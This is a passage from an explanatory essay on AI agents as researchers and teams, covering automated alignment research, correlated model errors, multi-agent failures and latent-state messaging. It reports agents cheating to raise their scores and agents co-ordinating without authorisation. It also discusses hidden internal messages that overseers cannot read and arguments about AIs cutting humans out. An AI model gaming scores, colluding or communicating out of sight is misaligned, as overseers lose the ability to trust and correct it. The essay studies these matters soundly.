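Criticism did not help much either. The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, not by redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same failures, though this agent did find a realistic dataset. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

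#### Research with a score to raise

AI agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and following harmful instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the results on a shared forum. They never saw the test questions.

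For each test, the researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising the score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. A method also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

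The leading method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on another test, one on which the agents had not been trying to improve scores. The chosen methods also helped with almost every problem in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

On the seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, the agents also overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. But each person had submitted a plan after at most eight hours and could not revise it, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem. If 150 equally good methods differed only by luck, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The comparison therefore shows that many cheap attempts can beat one careful attempt when a good test is available, but not that an agent has better ideas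 than a person. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

No human laboratory could match the speed of this trial and error. But it is much less useful when nobody has written a test. Anthropic, where part of the team worked, says the evaluations are only proxies for behaviour in the real world. The researchers also found agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

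### Errors that every copy shares

People often catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones. If three independent checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults, only 0.1 per cent of faults get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three identical checkers all miss the same 10 per cent, so the second and third catch nothing the first missed.

Even a modest overlap in the faults that checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults. Half of these are faults that none of the three can detect, and each checker misses the rest independently. Together they would miss about 5 per cent of all faults, compared with 0.1 per cent if all their errors were independent. Adding more checkers of the same kind would not bring the figure below 5 per cent. Shared training, data or design can cause such correlated errors, which would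 be a serious problem for a laboratory staffed by copies of the same artificial mind.

Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, answered by many more models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

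Random choice is a weak standard, since people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. The figures also don't show how often two models fail on the same question, which is what matters for checkers.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having AI models rank real CVs for imaginary firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Similarly, 20 AI reviewers could all reject the same new idea.

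Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the answers of others. The markers gave less accurate models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A physical experiment doesn't have this bias. Holst's guinea pigs fell ill regardless of which theory the experimenters believed. Even very intelligent minds would therefore have a reason to keep running trials after they thought they knew the answer.

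### Do AI systems narrow the search?

Similar minds might also propose similar ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning practically the same content. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Similarity between different models' answers averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

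Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are very low, but said these were only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, though Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

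Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. About 80 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, although a few called it a pickpocket or a glacier. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study are a closer case to invention than metaphors are. To reduce sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. For power seeking, 95 per cent used another familiar technique. This narrow focus did not obviously hurt the agents. Those that explored more widely did not score higher, and on two problems the agents changed technique when another worked better. But nobody knows how well the methods they never tried would have worked.

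Human scientists may be narrowing their work too as they adopt AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. According to the University of Chicago, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

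These findings are associations, and productive scientists in fields with plenty of data may be quicker to adopt AI. Scientists' incentives are also a plausible cause, because each scientist gains by working where the tools already work well, even if all of them would gain from a wider search. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the models themselves are a cause, which are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new.

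### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Researchers have tried several ways to increase variety or reduce shared error, mostly on a small scale.

| Remedy | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is supposed to give more varied text | Jiang and colleagues | 61 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 |
| Prompts designed to bring out different answers | Schaeffer and colleagues | Measured variety rose reliably |
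| An AI judge that rejects unoriginal proposals | Chen and colleagues | Novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking |
| Five agents that start from five different human ideas | Chen and colleagues | No improvement in scores |
| Models from different companies | Kim and colleagues | Less overlap in errors, but still a great deal among accurate models |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p sampling does not increase variety in the first place, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies. Prompting takes little effort and anyone can do it, but greater variety in wording or subject does not necessarily produce better inventions. Chen and colleagues' novelty judge is the most relevant test, and it had mixed results. In realistic conversations, the more original method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

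Farrell and colleagues propose communities of differing models that debate one another, but they have not tested the idea. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* proposes AI that seeks out surprising results and gives scientists new ways to observe and experiment. This idea is also untested, but if it worked, it would supply facts that no existing model had learned.

Keeping agents apart might preserve variety, but it would also stop them from learning from one another. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from their work on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap, down from 23.3 per cent. The researchers ran each version only once, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

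## Would artificial minds misunderstand one another?

Chen and colleagues' agents did better when they could read one another's results on a shared forum. But a message helps only if the reader understands it as the writer meant it, and people often don't. Sometimes the channel is too narrow, so the sender leaves out something the receiver needs. Sometimes the two make different background assumptions, as people did when "lime juice" could mean the juice of either lemons or limes. Some skills are tacit, meaning that people can use them but have never put them into words, like a bow maker's feel for good wood. And some senders want to mislead, like a merchant shipowner who gave his crew adulterated juice and had no reason to mention it.

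Artificial minds would escape some of these causes of misunderstanding, depending on whether they were copies of one model and whether they did the same job. The loss of a spacecraft in 1999 helps separate the causes, because investigators could reconstruct what each team knew and what it sent to the other.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that left Earth on 11 December 1998 and reached Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it and ran its systems from Denver, while a small team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how they lost it.

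The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to keep itself pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its lopsided solar panel, so momentum built up in the wheels, and small thrusters had to fire regularly to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators used to work out the spacecraft's path.

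The written specification required the file to use newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so a push that should have appeared in the file as 4.45 appeared as 1. The navigation software treated every figure as metric, so it underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

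The navigators had several chances to find the mistake. For four months they could not use the file because it had formatting errors, so they estimated the thrusters' pushes themselves after emails told them when the thrusters were firing. Within a week of starting to use the file in April 1999, they saw that something was wrong with it. But their radio measurements showed only motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft was also sending back its own calculations in the correct units, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They discussed the conflicting data by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

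The last planned course correction was meant to bring the orbiter within 226 km of the surface. The navigators lowered their estimate to between 150 and 170 km over the next week, and to 110 km about an hour before arrival. Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at 80 km. Staff discussed an emergency manoeuvre, but nobody had prepared one. The signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted and never came back. Later calculations put the closest approach at 57 km. The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies four days after the loss, and the teams had the explanation two days later. Robin Lloyd (1999), in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

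The misunderstanding came from different background assumptions, since the program's figures were in one unit and the navigators assumed another. There was room to send the missing information, because a unit label would have taken only a few characters, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone. A lack of unwritten knowledge probably played a smaller part, as the navigators had joined shortly before launch, had missed the design reviews and did not know the spacecraft well. People had a motive to withhold information only after the loss, when the board found that those working on the next Mars landing had become defensive and were communicating badly as a result.

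The board called the unit error the root cause, but NASA defines a root cause as only the first step in the chain that somebody could have controlled. Many of the eight contributing causes the board listed help explain why nobody caught the error. They include too few navigators, poor training and inadequate testing of the ground software. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, also stressed the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

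### Which minds would share these causes?

| Cause | Copies of one model | Different models | Agents with different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow channel | Remains with text, though copies can exchange internal states | Remains, and internal states need translating | Often worse, because each has more to explain |
| Different assumptions | Same habits at first, then different contexts | Different habits from the start | Likely even between copies |
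| Tacit skill | Shared if it came from training | Each model needs its own training | Skill learned on one task may stay with that agent |
| Motives to mislead | Same dispositions, but possibly opposed instructions | Owners may be rivals | Likely if each agent is rewarded separately |

Two copies of a model start with the same knowledge and interpret text in the same way. If one writes a figure without a unit, the other will probably assume the unit the first would have assumed. They diverge once their contexts differ, because a model's answers depend on the text in front of it as well as on its training. Suppose one copy writes a spacecraft's thruster program after reading a data sheet in pounds, while another handles navigation after reading a specification in newtons. Each could behave sensibly given what it had read, but they would still lose the spacecraft because their units didn't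 match.

The navigating copy could fix this in seconds by reading the data sheet too, but it would first have to suspect a problem. Different models also learn from much of the same human writing, so they share many conventions, but they are less likely than copies to guess the same meaning when a message is ambiguous. Emulations of two different people would be in a similar position.

Copying an artificial mind avoids much of the difficulty of passing on tacit skill, because nobody has to put the skill into words. But what an agent learns on the job reaches other copies mainly through its notes, which may be as incomplete as a craftsman's instructions.

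Copies can also have reasons to mislead one another. A company might use one copy to negotiate for a buyer and another for a seller. An agent whose reward depends on appearing to finish a task might hide a failure from another copy of itself. Copies of one emulated person could develop separate interests as their lives diverged.

### Errors in a long chain

Misunderstandings can be rare and still ruin a long chain of work. If each handoff leaves a message intact with probability *p*, and nobody repairs an earlier error, the message survives *n* handoffs with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 handoffs:

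0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The message arrives intact only 37 per cent of the time at 99 per cent fidelity, and about 90 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent fidelity.

Checking and resending can achieve the same improvement without more reliable agents. Suppose a checker catches a fraction *c* of the garbled messages after each handoff and never rejects a good one. The sender tries again until a message passes. The probability that a handoff ends with the message intact is then:

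p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

| Errors the checker catches | Intact after one handoff | Intact after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Resending is cheap in this example, because it adds only about one message per hundred, though every message also needs a check.

The formula assumes that errors are random and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a sender who makes a mistaken assumption will make it again. If the navigators had read the thruster figures back to the engineers, both sides would have agreed on the number and still disagreed about the unit. If half of all errors come from assumptions that the checker shares, even a checker that catches all the rest leaves the 100-step chain at 60 per cent. Independent evidence, which the spacecraft's own calculations could have provided, can catch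 errors that repetition misses.

Computers can pass a file along a chain without changing a character, so information is lost when agents summarise, rewrite or interpret it. An agent at the end of the chain can avoid most of these losses by opening the original file. This works only if somebody kept the original and the agent has time to read it.

### How agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined teams of agents built with seven software frameworks. Six experts read records of the teams at work, known as traces, and sorted the failures into types without starting from a fixed list. Annotators labelled some of the same traces separately and refined the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI model then applied the finished list to a larger set of 1,642 traces, and its agreement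 with the human experts was 0.77.

The list has 14 types of failure in three classes.

| Class | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not knowing when to stop; disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning; drifting off the task; not asking for clarification |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly; checking too little; stopping too early |

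The 32 per cent figure overstates how often agents misunderstood one another. The most common type of failure in that class, at 13 per cent of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can happen without any other agent. Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information together make up about 10 per cent of all failures.

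One of the cases of withheld information resembles the orbiter's loss. An agent handling a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing until the team gave up.

The shares also depend on which teams the researchers studied. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version of the work, based on just over 200 traces, in which the share for misalignment between agents was 37 per cent and the share for system design was 42 per cent.

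Misread formats can be a much larger problem in individual systems. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, a framework called AgentVerse running a fairly small model. On one set of mathematics problems, 57 per cent of its failures were formatting errors that left the team with no final answer, and the rest were wrong answers.

#### Do newer models still fail this way?

The models in these studies are now old, but Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would prevent the failures, because many came from how people had designed the teams. Later work partly supports them. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a set of tests for agent teams, reports that larger models brought inconsistent gains. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones gave a confident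 answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

The largest of the newer studies is *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), in which agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields over several rounds. In 94.9 per cent of 3,211 failed debates, the agents had failed to correct an error. A high figure is to be expected, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition left an error uncorrected.

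The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 per cent of each group, but agents agreed too early in 71 per cent of the failed debates and 20 per cent of the successful ones. They stuck to a mistaken view of the question in 60 per cent of the failed debates and 8 per cent of the successful ones. The labels are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers hid the outcome only when labelling the successful debates.

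Teams whose agents all used the same model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but more often failed to recover from a mistake. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents using the same model co-ordinate easily but share blind spots. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting them look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts.

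All the debates used open models much less capable than the leading systems of October 2026. The results show that the old failures still occur in newer models of modest ability, but not how often the strongest models misunderstand one another.

### Exchanging internal states instead of words

Patel expected copies of a model to exchange internal states directly, and researchers have now tried this on a small scale. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, producing each from a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A model that reads the message has to turn the words back into numbers. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 methods that skip some or all of these conversions. Some pass on hidden states, and others pass on the cache, which is the numbers a model stores about text it has processed so that it needn't process it again.

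Liu calculates that each written word or part of a word carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state can have room for more than 40,000. The practical difference may be smaller, because a sender can write many words and much of a hidden state may be useless to the receiver. If two copies of one model have the same text, sending an ordinary cache of it adds no information, because the second copy can rebuild the cache by reading the text. Sending the cache saves time, but that saving can disappear if the cache is large and the network is slow.

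#### Measured gains

Some papers report large gains from sharing caches instead of text. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) tested agents that had been given different information. In early experiments, their method improved exact matches with the correct answer by 23 per cent and was 8.5 times as fast as exchanging text. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that another cache-sharing method beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and model pairs, though all the models were from the Qwen3 family.

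Such gains may not come from a wider channel. In *The Latent Bridge* (2026), a slow model guided a fast one through video games, and sending the guidance as internal states worked better than sending it as text. Adding older messages gave the fast model more text but made its play worse, because those messages described situations that had already passed.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the receiver was using what the sender had worked out. They replaced each internal message with one the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of hard mathematics questions, internal messages had raised a small model's score by 15 percentage points. With messages about the wrong problem, it kept 8.33 of those points, so only 6.67 came from the messages' content. The other 8.33 may have come from the extra computing or from some general effect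 of receiving a message.

In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of messages separately from the rest of a team's design. Their team ran in sequence as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judge, which gave the answer. They changed only what the judge received and averaged the scores over seven tests.

| What the answering agent received | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
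| The question alone | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| The other agents' instructions too, but none of their work | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Written messages from the other agents | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| Internal states from the other agents | 72.9% | 64.2% |

Using internal states hurt performance most in programming, where the larger model's score on one test fell from 82 to 30 per cent and much of its code was invalid. A faulty conversion between the numbers that come out of the model and those that go in was partly to blame, since removing that step largely restored the larger model's performance. The result therefore counts against this method but does not rule out better ones.

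Written messages also helped very little, adding only about 1.4 points to the judge's score with the instructions alone. All four agents could see the question, so they may have had little to tell one another. Experiments that give each agent different information are a better test of communication.

#### Limits between different models

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026), one copy of a small model read a passage that contained an answer, and another copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered correctly 18 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent when given the full passage. After a little training, it matched its full-passage score by consulting the first copy's cache of internal states alongside its own. But when the researchers replaced entries in its cache with very similar ones, its score fell to zero,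 so internal states that look nearly identical can have very different effects.

In the same study, every attempt to share states between models from different families failed. Liu explains that copies of one model need no translation, while models of different designs need a trained converter. Different models within the Qwen3 family did learn to exchange caches, which shows that closely related models can do so. But Deng and colleagues also mention a method called StateBridge that has worked across different models.

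A converter may need retraining for each new task. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), channels trained for one task brought no detectable benefit on other tasks. Text has the advantage that any model can read it, and Deng and colleagues say that every deployed system of this kind still uses it.

#### Messages that people cannot read

People can't read the internal states that agents exchange. After the Mars Climate Orbiter was lost, engineers could compare the figures in a file with the specification and find that they were off by a factor of 4.45. If two agents had exchanged hidden states instead, the investigators would have had to work out what thousands of numbers represented in the receiving model. An agent could also pass on false or stolen information without leaving any text for people to check.

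Liu proposes that agents send a short readable message along with the internal state, so that people can check the message while the internal state carries the detail. The two would have to match, and Liu cites evidence that checking the text alone can miss tampering with the cache. Writing the message and checking its accuracy would use up some of the time saved by avoiding text.

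## Would groups of artificial minds need managers, rules and checks?

Agents that understood every message perfectly could still interfere with or work against one another. Human organisations hire managers, write contracts and audit accounts even when everyone speaks the same language.

One reason is what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent (here a person, not an AI agent) who has his own interests and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a shipowner in London might send a captain to buy lemon juice in Sicily. The captain could buy watered-down juice and pocket the difference, and the owner would see only full casks. The owner can pay an inspector, give the captain a share of the profits or trust him, but all three cost something.

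Arranging work by contract is also expensive. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each service from one another. He answered that somebody has to find out prices, bargain and draw up an agreement for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those agreements with one, under which the employee follows instructions within certain limits. Directing people has costs too, so a firm stops growing when organising one more exchange inside it would cost as much as organising it outside.

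Fred Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, described how communication takes more of each person's time as a group grows, whatever people's motives. A group of *n* people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 10 workers form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. If everyone had to spend three minutes a day with each colleague, that would take each person 27 minutes in a group of 10 and almost five hours in a group of 100. With an eight-hour day, total useful work would peak at about 80 people and fall to zero at 161, when talking would fill the whole day.

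Faster minds would not necessarily raise this limit. If artificial minds worked and communicated a hundred times as fast as people, the best group size would still be about 80. It would rise only if communication sped up more than work did. If communication became ten times faster relative to work, the best size would be about 800.

Managers reduce the number of links. If ten team leaders each deal with ten workers, and a director deals with the leaders, 100 workers need only 110 links, and nobody has more than 11. But the organisation then has to support eleven people who do none of the original work, and news passes through more people.

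### Could artificial minds police one another cheaply?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about conflicting interests in their 2008 debate. Yudkowsky had written that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would collapse or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. He thought the economy depended on people's evolved habits of co-operation. In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures co-operate. He thought such creatures might need somewhat more policing, but a global economy would survive.

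In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant selfish humans, who have short attention spans. He argued that an AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code, so it would have much less trouble with disloyal advisers. He feared that AIs would co-ordinate easily and cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson's published reply did not address the inspection of source code.

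For Hanson to be right, cheating has to be a bad bet. Suppose an agent gains *g* if it gets away with cheating and loses *L* if it doesn't, and somebody catches it with probability *p*. Cheating does not pay if:

p > g / (g + L)

If a worker caught cheating loses nine times what it would gain by cheating undetected, checking slightly more than one job in ten is enough to deter it, provided that a check always exposes the cheat. An emulated accountant who wants to keep her job has a lot to lose, but an AI agent that runs for an hour and then stops may have nothing to lose, in which case somebody has to check every job. Its developer could threaten to retrain the model, but that would deter only a system whose goals include what later versions do.

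Yudkowsky's argument works only if inspecting an adviser reveals what it will do. That is easier to imagine for a program written line by line than for a language model, whose internal numbers developers only partly understand. Hanson also worried that a mind that opened its current beliefs to view might move its self-deception into the process that formed them, so he suggested audit trails showing where beliefs came from. The software that runs AI agents can already record everything they read, write and do, but that record may not contain the real reason for a decision.

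Monitoring also takes computing, and the monitors need checking too. If checking a job takes a tenth as much computing as doing it, and checking the check takes a tenth of that, all the checks together add only about 11 per cent to the total (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … ≈ 1.11). If each check takes half as much as the work it covers, the total doubles. Monitoring would therefore add little computing for work that is easy to verify, such as a formal proof. But deciding whether a researcher was right to abandon an idea can take as much effort as the research, in which case no amount of computing would be enough to check every checker.

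Copies of one mind might need less policing because they start with the same goals. Copies that all want a program to work, for example, are allies. But identical goals can still conflict. If each copy wants the highest score for itself, they are rivals, like two people who want the same promotion.

Agents may also fail to do what their employer wants. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some agents cheated to raise their scores. In August 2026 METR reported that a large population of AI agents had co-ordinated without authorisation, which shows that agents can co-operate without serving the organisation that runs them.

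Yudkowsky's estimate of how much effort policing would take depends on how reliably copies keep the same goals over a long project and how well inspection would reveal a difference. Nobody has yet settled either question.

### One agent against a team

Experiments on teams of AI agents usually avoid conflicts of interest by giving every agent the same assignment. Any trouble such a team has therefore probably comes from dividing the work, which makes these experiments a better test of Brooks's argument than of Yudkowsky's.

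In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the job and combined the results. Decentralised teams debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but the workers could also talk to one another. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total number of rounds.

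| Work | Success of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |

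The changes are relative, so the 81 per cent rise in financial analysis means that success rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Teams with a coordinator did better than independent teams in five of the six kinds of work, but clearly beat a lone agent only in financial analysis. The average effect of using a team, across all structures and tasks, was −0.3 per cent.

The financial work divided naturally among agents, but crafting did not. In the financial work, one agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could study the effects on its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although looking it up was instantaneous, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already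 see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the agents' messages to each other used up effort that could have gone into planning.

Teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes) as a single agent to reach the same performance. Hybrid teams used the most.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. This is weaker evidence for managers than it seems, because the researchers used records of token use to estimate how much extra work failures of co-ordination caused. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share that single agents failed. The amplification figures did not significantly help to predict success once the researchers had allowed for other measures of co-ordination.

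Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. A formula based on this and other patterns picked the best structure for 87 per cent of the combinations held back to test it, though it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success. All the models date from 2025, and the software and typed-command tests used only 20 tasks for each combination. Newer models working alone would exceed 45 per cent on many of these tasks, so teams would probably help less on those tasks. But people can also give newer models projects far too large for one agent.

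Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams, with between 1 and 32 agents building web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents, then rose. The paper calls eight the optimum, but total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent used the fewest. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests a better test from the economics of firms, which is to compare the added cost of one more agent with its added benefit. Tokens per agent aren't enough for that comparison because they leave out the quality of the work and how long it took.

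Wu and colleagues then tried a structure modelled on a surgical team, which Brooks had recommended for programmers. A coordinator gave specialists their tasks and passed on most of their messages. This system performed about as well as others and used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

AI companies have run much larger teams than these researchers did. Their accounts are less reliable because the companies sell the systems they describe and usually changed several things at once. But the accounts describe problems that a team of four would never encounter.

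Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes work at Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. The agents began as equals. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed in the meantime. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead.

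Cursor's next design had planners, which explored the project and created tasks, and workers, which finished one task at a time without consulting other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers spent about a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*). Cursor also tried an integrator to control quality and settle conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

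If bureaucratic caution comes from fear of losing a job or a promotion, it is hard to see why the agents were timid. In a later account from Cursor, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin says that agents had learned to leave core code alone, even when it needed to change, by working on existing programs alongside people. If so, training had passed on a human workplace habit to agents that had none of the original reasons for it. To fix this, Cursor let an agent break core code deliberately if it left a note explaining why.

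For this second account, published in July 2026, Cursor had its old and new systems rebuild SQLite, a database program, from 835 pages of documentation. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes in about two hours. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where two agents had changed the same part of a file and the software could not combine their versions. More than a thousand agents worked on a single file. Some planners, unaware of one another, designed the same component twice, and the project ended up with three separate packages for handling database queries.

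Other planners knew about one another and kept reversing each other's changes. They had the same goal but different ideas of the design, so goodwill would not have resolved the conflict. Cursor made planners record decisions in shared documents, told them never to let two branches of the project decide the same question, and gave merge conflicts to a neutral agent. It also added reviewers that saw different parts of the record or ran on different models.

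The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. After those four hours, its combinations of models had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of a test suite that the agents did not know existed, compared with 11 to 77 per cent for the old system. These results don't show which remedy helped most. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that SpaceX had recently bought the company behind Cursor, and Lin counts Grok 4.5 as one of Cursor's own models.

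Lin credits Coase with the idea that co-ordination costs grow faster than the work itself, though that is closer to Brooks's argument. Lin's own explanation for the hierarchy is that an agent handling a whole project has to keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context, and it tends to lose one of them. Splitting the work between planners who never write code and workers who never plan gives each agent less to keep track of. Yudkowsky thought this same limit on attention made agency problems worse for humans than for AI, but the AI agents of 2026 are more limited in this way than he imagined.

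Hierarchy also saved money. Using GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, while using Claude Opus 4.8 to plan and a cheaper model for the rest cost $1,339 and produced work of similar quality.

#### A team without a manager

Anthropic's experiment used no planner. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file, and if two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made one of them choose another. Otherwise, the agents could communicate only through the code and the notes they left in it.

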